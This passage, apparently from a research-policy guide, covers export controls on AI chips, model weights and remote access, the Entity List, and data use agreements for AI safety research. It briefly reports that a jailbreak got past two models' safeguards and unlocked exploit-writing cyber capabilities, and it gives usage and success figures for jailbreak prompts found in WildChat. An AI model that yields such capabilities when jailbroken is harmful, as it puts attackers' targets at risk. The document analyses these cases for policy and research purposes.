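Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. Its controls mainly apply when somebody sends technology abroad, for example by emailing it or opening a file on a laptop overseas. They also cover some transfers inside the country that could help a foreign weapons programme. Technology in the public domain is exempt, and so is "basic scientific research". The second exemption is narrower than the American one because it leaves out research aimed mainly at a practical goal. A project to build a better filter for a commercial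 chatbot might therefore not be exempt until the researchers publish it.

Britain instead checks many foreign researchers before they arrive. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, nationals of most countries need a certificate from the Foreign Office before studying or researching certain sensitive subjects at postgraduate level, including computer science and AI. Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and several other allies are exempt. A certificate can take several weeks, so a Chinese doctoral student may wait longer to join a British group than an American group would spend checking a routine project. After joining, the student can usually see the group's work without another licence.

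## Export rules on chips, models and partner institutions

The exclusion for published research covers a group's discoveries, but not the chips the group uses, a company's unpublished model weights, or a server the university ships to a partner abroad. Separate export rules cover these, and most don't affect ordinary work on an American campus. The main exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two commercial AI models and their developer switched the models off for everyone.

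### Which chips are controlled

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main test is a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

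The strictest controls apply to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and to some slower data-centre chips with high performance for their area. The A100, released in 2020, is just above that threshold at 4,992. The RTX 3090 gaming cards in many academic desktops are below it.

A university can buy any of these chips in the United States and let foreign students use them. The law controls sending the chips abroad and releasing the technology for designing or making them. A Chinese doctoral student can train a model on a campus H100 because using the chip reveals nothing secret about how Nvidia makes it.

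The export-control office needs to know when hardware leaves the campus. Lending a server to a foreign partner or shipping one to the university's own overseas campus is an export. Surplus sales are easier to overlook, because a server with eight A100s from 2021 may look obsolete to the group replacing it. A dealer who sends it abroad may still need a licence, so the university should ask where the server is going and record the answer.

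Sending chips to China became slightly easier in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the Bureau of Industry and Security's presumption that it would refuse a licence with case-by-case review for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. These include the H200 but not the newer B200. Among other things, the exporter must certify that American buyers have enough of the chip and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment. These conditions are easier for a manufacturer to meet than for a university, which would struggle to certify the national supply of H200s in order to send one server to a partner in Shanghai.

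### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts some of this remote access. BIS released it on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November.

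According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the main test is whether an exporter knows that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to organisations with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If so, the exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to that centre. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites are exempt.

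The table converts the threshold into a number of GPUs by dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's TPP and rounding up. It uses Nvidia's speeds for 8-bit numbers without the sparsity shortcut, which doubles the advertised figures.

| GPU | Trillions of operations a second | TPP | GPUs needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 758 |
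| B200 | 4,500 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 334 |

At the 2024 price of $31,250 each, 758 H100s would cost about $24 million. The threshold applies only to the computing power that covered customers can use, so a large data centre with few Chinese customers stays below it. Isambard-AI, a British national research machine in Bristol, has 5,448 GPUs of roughly H100 performance and would exceed the threshold only if it gave Chinese organisations about one in seven of them. Because TPP measures speed, not hours of use, a Chinese partner could use 100 H100s for years without reaching the threshold, but might exceed it by using 800 for a week.

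An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading customers across several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Some academic computing networks might fit that description, although many only let researchers apply to use several separate machines through one website.

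### Campus clusters and overseas partners

The rule does not appear to cover clusters on American campuses. BIS describes its purpose as controlling computing power in "foreign data centers". The licence requirement applies to data centres "wherever located", but only exports, reexports and in-country transfers trigger it, and these regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. Buying a GPU from an American supplier and installing it in Ohio therefore does not require a licence under this rule.

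Two export rules may affect overseas partners. One limits computing power for Chinese and other covered customers, though few universities will reach that limit. The other is new and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that somebody will pass them on. It has no 12,000,000 threshold, so it can affect a single server.

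| Case | Does the November rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese student runs jobs on an American campus cluster | No, because nobody has exported a chip |
| A university in China logs in to an American campus cluster | Apparently not, although the conditions of a grant may forbid the collaboration |
| A British university gives a Chinese university the use of 50 H100s | No, because 50 H100s have a total TPP of about 792,000 |
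| A British cluster gives Chinese companies the use of 800 H100s | Yes |
| A supplier ships eight H100s to a university in Singapore | Yes, whoever will use them |
| An American university ships eight H100s to its own campus in Singapore | Probably not, but it must file reports |

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a rule with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, which must file monthly reports if they use it. The exemption presumably covers universities too. The rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where several American universities have campuses. The exemption for the five newly added countries does not extend to these two.

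A data centre that already provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to the covered customers has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. A university association could submit a comment asking BIS to confirm that campus clusters are outside the rule and to explain how it would treat a network of academic machines.

### The case for and against the remote-access rule

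BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that help design weapons or carry out cyber-espionage, and it calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The argument is hard to dismiss, because a company in Shenzhen can train a model just as well on chips in Malaysia as on chips at home.

Much of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the 132-page rule skipped the usual notice and comment period. An error in the threshold or the definition of linked data centres would therefore take effect before the people affected could point it out. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, said, "I have never seen a BIS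 rule that was not written by BIS." Johnson describes the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries, but whether it applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

The January policy on selling chips to China and the November rule on renting them abroad both let the government see who is using the chips, which it often couldn't do when a Chinese company rented them abroad. The two can look inconsistent because BIS now considers licences for selling H200s directly to China while tightening the rules on renting the same chip in Singapore. However, a company that sells to China under the January policy must disclose any remote users in China and several other countries, and BIS will also consider applications under the November rule case by case.

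The direct effect on American safety researchers is probably small. Indirectly, a cautious cloud company in Singapore might turn away a research project with a Chinese partner because checking the partner's ownership would cost more than the project would pay. It is too early to know whether this will happen.

### The control on model weights

BIS first controlled the weights of AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, combined worldwide chip licensing with a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. The weight control did not cover open-weight models, so it required nothing of groups that downloaded their models.

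The export control on model weights addressed the risk that they would be stolen or transferred. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but its weights are a file that someone can copy. A hostile government that obtained the file could run the model without safeguards, and chip controls would have done little to stop it. The control on weights would have affected a university mainly if a company shared closed weights with it and someone then wanted to send them to a partner abroad.

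The control never had much practical effect. Companies would generally have had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The classification for weights, ECCN 4E091, stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, so for about 18 months university lawyers had to deal with a control that BIS had promised not to enforce.

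Critics thought the whole rule was too broad and rushed. SIA, the trade association of American chip companies, called it "poorly calibrated" and complained that BIS had not formally consulted the industry (SIA, 2025). It also rejected BIS's claim that the rule would affect only the most serious risks. These criticisms were aimed mostly at the chip licences. The control on closed weights was narrower, and the security argument for it remains strong, even if an export licence is a weak defence against someone willing to steal the weights.

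Since 19 November 2026, the regulations have had no specific entry for model weights. A group that receives closed weights from a company should still ask whether the company has classified them under another entry, and it must still follow the company's contract. Commerce has shown that it can restrict a model without a published entry.

### The June 2026 order against Claude

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

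The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Such letters are private, and Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found nothing new in the method but called the order's breadth unprecedented.

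A jailbreak reportedly prompted the order. Researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and could use their cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. An American company then raised the problem with senior officials. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and also present in other companies' models.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and the partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

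### Whether using a model is an export

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Courts usually dismiss a case once the government withdraws the action at issue, so the court may never rule on the main legal questions.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce relied on two powers. It can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

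Commerce also had to treat a model as something it could control. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, but the letter did not identify anything that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were needed for. The 2025 control had covered a model's weights, which are a file, while the June order covered the model itself.

The larger dispute is about remote access. A Canadian lawyer who types a question into Claude receives an answer, but not the weights or the source code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if they received no controlled technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in late June. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have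 that power.

Commerce could reply that those opinions dealt with ordinary software, years before programs could write a network attack on request. A bill that Congress hasn't passed is also weak evidence of what existing law means. And if an answer contains controlled technical information, sending it to a foreign person might well be an export. But this supports controls on particular answers much better than it supports banning all foreign users, even for tasks such as spreadsheet help.

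The November chip rule avoids part of this problem because it applies to chips, which BIS can clearly control. It requires a licence to send a chip to a data centre or to change what the data centre uses it for. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does not completely overturn it. A university can therefore still reasonably assume that a foreign student's ordinary use of a commercial model is not an export, unless Commerce sends the provider another letter.

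### What the order meant for universities

The well-documented worldwide shutdown cut off university users of the two models along with everyone else. The order also treated foreign nationals inside the United States as foreign users, with no general exception for students or researchers. Published accounts mostly discuss companies, so the number of academic studies the order interrupted is much less clear.

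A group halfway through testing Fable 5 would have had to stop, and one comparing several companies' models could not have finished on schedule. If Anthropic changed its safeguards during the interruption, results from before and after it might also differ. Universities don't obviously qualify as operators or defenders of critical infrastructure, so most academic groups probably still had no access to Mythos 5 after 26 June.

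If Anthropic had been able to apply the ban only to foreigners, universities might have been worse off. Americans would have kept their access, but laboratories would have had to check each user's nationality and keep foreign members from seeing the model's answers. Because so many doctoral students in computer science are foreign, many groups would have had to either give up the model or exclude a large part of their staff from work that used it.

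The order could also discourage red teaming. A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak normally wants the developer to fix it, but in June news of a jailbreak contributed to a worldwide shutdown. Some researchers may now hesitate to report a weakness, and others may report it only to the company, though there is no direct evidence of either yet.

Commerce's strongest argument for using a private letter is urgency. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in important systems, even a few weeks of open access could do serious damage, and a letter can take effect at once, while a normal rule would take far longer to write. The strongest objection is that outsiders cannot check the evidence behind a private letter or plan for the next order. Just Security notes that the government did not publicly explain why it chose Anthropic, which the Defense Department had already designated a supply-chain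 risk in February. Some observers therefore suspected that the government was targeting the company.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order made developers and their customers worry about further intervention. A university group can limit the damage from a sudden shutdown by saving every response along with the exact model version, and by running part of the study on an open-weight model that nobody can switch off. The open-weight results would not replace the missing ones, but the group could still publish them.

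### Partners on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and other organisations that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Exporters usually need a licence to ship to them, even for ordinary items that could go elsewhere in the same country without one. The list includes Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, which both do a lot of work for the Chinese military.

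The list restricts exports but does not by itself ban all contact. An American professor can read a paper from Harbin, discuss published results with its authors and download a model they have released. Sending them a server, a sensor or unpublished code may be restricted. Even when export law allows a joint project, a grant's research-security conditions may forbid it.

A Chinese student who graduated from Harbin and now studies in Michigan is not a listed entity, but giving unpublished technology to a visiting scholar who still works for Harbin may count as giving it to Harbin. Universities therefore check suppliers, research partners and visitors' employers against the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several restricted-party lists.

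The Entity List also affects safety researchers who find faults in Chinese models. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, is on the list. An American group can download GLM without exporting anything to Zhipu, although a state or university ban on Chinese models may prevent this. Reporting a weakness to Zhipu is harder if the group plans to keep the details out of its paper, as it might for the most dangerous weaknesses. The listing can then require a licence, even for information the group could send freely to another Chinese developer.

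### The affiliates rule

A company on the Entity List could try to avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS addressed this with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any organisation at least 50% owned by listed entities. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that indirect ownership counts and that BIS adds up the shares of several listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a robotics start-up and another owns 25%, the rule covers the start-up.

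For universities, the rule matters most when a partner is a company, a joint venture or a research institute with corporate owners. It matters less when the partner is a state university, since these seldom have shareholders. A university that once searched an export-control list for a partner's name would now have to trace the partner's owners, and their owners in turn, and check whether any of them are on the list.

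AAU and two other university associations accepted the need to stop evasion but objected to leaving universities to work out which organisations were affiliates. They pointed out that BIS had not promised to publish its own decisions on this, so several universities might each investigate the same partner and reach different answers. The rule also did not define how much investigation was enough.

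The associations' strongest objection concerns partners whose ownership a university cannot establish. If a university has reason to think that a listed entity owns part of a partner but cannot find out how much, it must resolve the question or seek a licence. Liability is strict, so a university can break the rule without meaning to. The associations expected many universities to drop worthwhile partnerships with institutions in countries where companies disclose little about their owners. They made this prediction soon after the rule took effect and gave no count of lost collaborations.

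The associations also expected BIS to receive many more precautionary licence applications than it had planned for. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce applications by only 245 across the whole economy. More than a hundred American universities do substantial research, so two applications from each could nearly reach that figure. The associations asked BIS to publish its decisions in a searchable database and to waive penalties for universities that had followed clear standards in good faith. These changes would keep the restriction on real affiliates while removing much of the duplicated work.

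The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025. It was due to return automatically a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through 10 January 2027.

The extension had more to do with trade negotiations than with the universities' objections. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the truce, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing extended a suspension of its own controls for two months from the same date. BIS said it would consider the public comments in later rulemaking.

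The two-month extension leaves universities little time to plan. During the suspension, partial ownership by a listed company is still a reason to look more closely at a partner, but the restrictions don't apply automatically. If the rule returns in January, a project that began in December could need a licence. The associations' request for special treatment of existing partnerships remains unanswered. A university making a new agreement with a foreign company would be sensible to ask about ownership now and include a clause that lets it pause the exchange of equipment or unpublished technology.

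## Agreements for obtaining and sharing data

To measure the harm a model does in ordinary use, researchers need records that other organizations hold. AI companies have most of them, and hospitals, social media platforms and other universities have some. Unless the records are public, the university usually has to sign a data use agreement before its researchers may see them.

### What outside records could show

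Real conversations show which attacks people use as well as which ones work. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations with OpenAI's models and searched them for seven well-known jailbreaking prompts. Software flagged 71% of the responses to the most effective prompt as toxic, but only about 45 people used it. Another prompt worked 16% of the time but was used by about 531 people, so a developer who knew only the success rates might fix the wrong one first.

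Researchers could use a company's misuse records to learn what users did before it banned them and how often it banned the wrong people. Incident reports could reveal near misses that never reach the news. To find out whether a chatbot worsened someone's illness, researchers might need to link the person's conversations to medical records, which have their own privacy rules. The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital share partly de-identified records for research only under a data use agreement, as Jwa, Norgaard and Poldrack explain in *Can I have your data?* (2025).

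### The clauses of a data use agreement

The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), the association that conducts the faculty workload surveys, publishes a standard agreement for American universities. FDP's template (2024) has 14 general clauses, plus separate terms for each kind of data. These six matter most to a safety group.

| Clause | What the template requires | What it could mean for a safety study |
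|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | The group uses the data only for the project described in an attachment | A group that received chat logs to study jailbreaks needs an amendment to study loneliness |
| Named users | Only the university's own people who need the data, and any outside collaborators the agreement lists, may use them | A new co-author at another university has to wait for a change to the contract |
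| Security | The university sets up administrative, technical and physical safeguards, and meets any special requirements | Sending the logs to a commercial model for grading could break the agreement |
| Publication review | The provider has 30 days to review a paper and 10 to review an abstract, and may ask for 30 more days | The group has to finish its paper well before a conference deadline |
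| Deletion | The group follows the provider's instructions at the end, but may keep one copy for legal or verification purposes | The general clauses do not mention models trained on the data, so the parties should settle that in advance |
| Liability | The university is responsible for damage from its use of the data, and neither side indemnifies the other | The university pays if it leaks the logs, but makes no open-ended promise to cover the provider's losses |

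The publication clause is fairly mild. The provider reviews the paper to check that it protects the data, and may delay publication only to protect proprietary information. The review and delay periods total 60 days, within the 90 days Stanford allows for a sponsor's review. A company veto over publication would be a much bigger problem, because many universities refuse such terms and accepting them can end the export-control exemption.

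### Which comes first, the contract or the ethics board

A university that signs FDP's agreement gives an assurance that it has completed any ethics review the study needs, so the contracts office may wait for the ethics board. But the board may also want to see the contract, because its terms can determine whether the study needs review. Jwa and colleagues explain that coded data can count as non-identifiable under the Common Rule if an agreement bars the researchers from obtaining the key to the code. FDP's terms for de-identified data include such a ban and forbid attempts to identify or contact anyone without the provider's written approval.

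In *Model Data Use Agreements*, O'Hara advises researchers to ask the provider at the start whether it wants ethics approval before it considers a request. A group can then give the ethics board a draft agreement instead of waiting for the final one. The group should also check what the people in the data originally agreed to. Jwa and colleagues argue that researchers who promised participants that nobody would share their records have an ethical duty to keep that promise, even when the Common Rule doesn't apply.

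### Who negotiates, and how long it takes

The sponsored programmes office or legal counsel usually reviews the terms of a data use agreement, sometimes with information security staff. Under CU Boulder's *Data Transfer and Use Agreements (DTUA/DUAs)*, contract officers negotiate agreements that cost nothing, and the purchasing office handles any that require a payment.

The University at Albany's *How long will the Data Use Agreement review process take?* gives a time of four to six weeks for the university's own review, or longer if the university has to negotiate with the data provider. O'Hara says the full process can take up to a year, especially between parties that have never exchanged data.

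*Assessment of Time and Resources Required to Share Data* (2022), which followed requests for data from medical trials, gives the most detailed count. The median wait from request to delivery was 88 days, and the longest was 831. Researchers and data holders exchanged an average of 23 emails per dataset. These figures probably understate the problem, because they cover only data that arrived. Another 16 requests were still open, seven of them after 854 days. The investigators of three studies wanted to share their data but could not get institutional approval.

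Larger collaborations take longer. Jwa and colleagues tell researchers to expect about eight months of work to obtain brain scans by direct request, and up to 24 months in some cases. *Combining Three Cohorts of World Trade Center Rescue/Recovery Workers* describes a project whose legal agreements took 31.5 months from the start of funding. The project also needed agreements with 13 state cancer registries, so it is an extreme case.

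All of these figures except Albany's and O'Hara's come from health research, and comparable figures for chatbot logs are hard to find. Health researchers often want to share data with one another, but a company may have little reason to share its data. Andrey Fradkin, a business professor at Boston University, told Times Higher Education in *Academics frustrated by delays in releasing research data* (2020) that sharing data with academics is a low priority for most companies, and that when they have a specific problem, they prefer to pay researchers for unpublished work.

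University lawyers get much of the blame for delays in data use agreements. Mello, Triantis and colleagues interviewed university contract negotiators for a 2020 article in *Science*, which the blog post *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication* (2021) quotes at length. Negotiators at 13 of 48 universities had abandoned an agreement because of indemnity terms. The article suggests that negotiators spend too much time on these terms when the data are low-risk, but should insist on the right to publish. Researchers also cause delays. Research Professional News' *Inefficiencies in crafting data use agreements are a bigger problem than 'overlawyering'* covers a survey of 59 university officials, in which the two biggest barriers were slow replies from faculty and administrators' workload.

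### Standard templates

A template saves time only if both sides accept it. According to the *Academic Data Contributor Data Use Agreement* of Vivli, a medical data repository, researchers can only accept or decline the terms Vivli has settled with the organisations that supply the data. In Britain, *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports that 38 of its research cohorts, or 90%, accept its standard legal agreements. The committees that control the data take a median of 28 days to decide on a request. If the portal already holds the data, researchers typically get access within 24 hours of returning the completed agreement.

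FDP's template leaves more room for negotiation and was written for American law. Innovation Growth Lab's *Data Sharing Agreement Template* (2026) covers European and British data-protection law. *From concept to approval*, an account of a Belgian health-data project, found that institutions and their legal departments often insist on their own templates, which brings back the negotiation that a standard form is meant to avoid.

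Templates will probably help least with AI companies, because they can't settle a disagreement about who controls the results. Mello told Times Higher Education that many companies insist on a right to withhold findings. Others demand expensive security even for low-risk data, and some researchers have cancelled projects because their university could not provide it.

### Public collections of conversations

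Researchers can use public datasets without negotiating for access. To build WildChat, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a website that required no account. Before chatting, users had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data. A second window then asked them to confirm that the researchers could publish it. The team used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced IP addresses with codes.

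The original WildChat release had a licence from the Allen Institute for AI. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, has an Open Data Commons Attribution licence, according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026). That licence lets anyone reuse and adapt the collection, even commercially, if they credit the source.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a free website where people could try and compare chatbots. Visitors consented through the site's terms of use, which is a weaker form of consent than WildChat's two separate questions. But the licence protects users better, because it forbids downloaders from identifying anyone or passing the data on, and lets the publisher demand deletion. It is in effect a click-through data use agreement, which a student may lack the authority to accept.

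A user's consent does not cover other people the user writes about. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, and its researchers reported the sensitive examples to the dataset's maintainers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that the maintainers took steps to remove additional personal information after researchers notified them. The maintainers cannot remove it from copies that people have already downloaded, and the attribution licence does not let them demand deletion.

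Both collections have helped research on misuse, and *WildVis* (2024) offers a tool for searching them. But the people in WildChat differ from ordinary ChatGPT users. Zhao and colleagues expect that it overrepresents people who work in technology or use the Reddit forums where the link was shared, and they suspect that anonymity attracted more toxic requests. The larger version also has huge unexplained spikes in daily conversations, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only data from before September 2024. It also treats its results about individual users with caution, because a hashed IP address does not reliably identify one person.

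### Logs that participants donate

Researchers can also ask users for their own chat histories, which services such as ChatGPT let them download. Participants can remove private passages before sharing the histories, answer a questionnaire, and agree to let the researchers link the conversations to medical records. No company has to approve the study. Researchers studying a particular harm can recruit people who say they experienced it.

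Studies that use donated conversation logs need ethics review. The samples are usually small, and people who volunteer their most private conversations may not be typical users. If donors delete embarrassing passages, they may also remove what the researchers most need to see. Donated logs are useful for learning how a harm develops, but these limitations make them poor for estimating how many users it affects.

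### The OpenAI–MIT study

Only the company can analyse a full range of its users' conversations. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a joint investigation of whether ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of ordinary users and a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in more detail.

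| | Ordinary users | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, with a random comparison group; 4,076 survey responses | 981 people who completed the trial, out of 2,539 recruited |
| Conversations | More than 3 million | 31,857 |
| Length | Three months | 28 days, with at least five minutes of use a day |
| Basis for using the data | OpenAI's policy on user data | Informed consent, with approval from WCG, a commercial ethics board |
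| Access to the conversations | Automated classifiers only, with no human review | OpenAI, then MIT after OpenAI had removed personal details |

To analyze ordinary users, OpenAI had a language model check each conversation for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar things. The model made about 36 million classifications, and OpenAI kept only the labels. Most heavy users rarely or never showed these signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

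The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, so these results don't show that longer use caused the harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

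OpenAI controlled the data in both parts. MIT's researchers received conversations from the trial only after the company processed them, and the classifiers ran on ordinary users' conversations inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI published the classifiers' instructions, so another group can try them on WildChat, but nobody outside the company can check how often the classifiers mislabelled the 3 million conversations. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes, and they had checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples.

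The arrangement still produced knowledge that a university could not have obtained alone, since few academic groups could configure a thousand ChatGPT accounts or follow thousands of heavy users for months. Unlike the Zurich team on Reddit, Phang and colleagues also declined to experiment on ordinary users' well-being without the users' agreement. The main weakness is that such studies happen only when a company is interested. O'Hara notes that data providers sometimes refuse because they fear what the results will show, and advises researchers to propose something useful to the provider. Following that advice makes a request more likely to succeed but favours questions the company wants answered.

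### European rules on data and models

As Jwa and colleagues explain, the GDPR generally covers coded data because it treats data as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice softened this position by accepting that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A European group with a copy of WildChat would still struggle to rely on that ruling, because users often identify themselves in the text.

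The law can also apply to a model that researchers train on such data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting somebody's data from it is insignificant. Before releasing the weights, a group that fine-tunes a model on real conversations should therefore test whether the model repeats them.

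Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to obtain non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to minors and mental health. A national regulator first checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The company may ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk. The right could help a group that wants a social network's data on AI-generated abuse, but it covers chatbot conversations only if the European Commission has designated the service that holds them as a very large platform or search engine.

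### American limits on models and bulk data

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) bars researchers from sharing generative models trained on genomic data from its controlled-access repositories, or the models' parameters. It also bars them from putting the data into public AI tools. NIH calls the ban on sharing models a temporary pause and explains that a model may memorise and leak its training data. In December 2025, NIH also proposed common rules for protecting research participants' data.

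A safety group that studies such a model can publish its findings, but other groups can't check them on the same weights. The restriction is reasonable as long as nobody can reliably show that a model has memorised nothing. But it also makes memorisation harder to rule out, because outside researchers can't attack the model to see what it leaks.

Since 8 April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted transfers of large sets of Americans' sensitive data to people and organisations tied to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, according to WashU's *Research Data*. The size threshold depends on the type of data. For example, the rule covers human genomes from more than 100 people and health data from more than 10,000, so a large set of conversations about users' illnesses could qualify. The rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data, according to EDUCAUSE Review's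 *DOJ Finalizes Rule Prohibiting and Restricting Foreign Transfer of Personal Sensitive Data*.

Unlike the deemed-export rule, the bulk-data rule depends heavily on where a person is. The University of Rochester tells researchers that someone the rule normally covers can generally use the data while in the United States, but not after leaving. A visiting scholar from a Chinese university could therefore work on the data in an American laboratory but could not log in after returning to Beijing. Bringing someone to the United States just to receive the data could count as evasion.

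The Justice Department's rule exempts research under a federal grant, as well as some clinical studies and submissions to drug regulators. COGR's *Response to DOJ NPRM*, from an association of research universities, objected that the proposed rule did not generally exempt research without federal money. Many safety projects rely on private foundations, so they may face a restriction that a federally funded group doing the same work does not. The rule mainly targets commercial dealings such as selling or licensing data, so an unpaid exchange between co-authors probably falls outside it. Universities still have to check, and the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, expects them to review every international collaboration that involves the covered kinds of data.

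### What outsiders cannot find out

Researchers without a company's cooperation can't reliably estimate how many users a chatbot harms, because no public dataset represents all users. They can test a safeguard, but they can't see how often it fails for real users or how many innocent people it blocks. They also can't check whether the incidents a company publishes are typical of the ones it keeps private.

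Some questions are hard even for the company to answer. OpenAI's analysis found a small group of heavy users who showed more emotional attachment over time. Phang and colleagues knew too little about these users to tell whether the model or something else in the users' lives had caused the change. Finding out would require linking conversations to personal histories, which would make a leak much more dangerous.

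Privacy is a good reason to leave these gaps. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and most never agreed to let a university read those conversations. Each laboratory with a copy is another place they could leak from, and nobody can undo a leak. If users knew strangers might read their messages, some might stop asking for help with suicidal thoughts or an abusive partner.

However, this argument is against handing over conversations, and many safety questions can be answered with totals alone. A company could run an outside group's analysis on its own machines and release the counts, without anyone reading ordinary users' messages. The outside group could measure the classifiers' error rate separately, on conversations from people who had agreed to let researchers read them. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to run the analysis on the right data, unless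 an independent auditor could check.

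## The same research inside an AI company

An AI company's own researchers can study conversations that outsiders must negotiate access to, and they need fewer outside approvals for most other work too. How much time this saves depends on the study.

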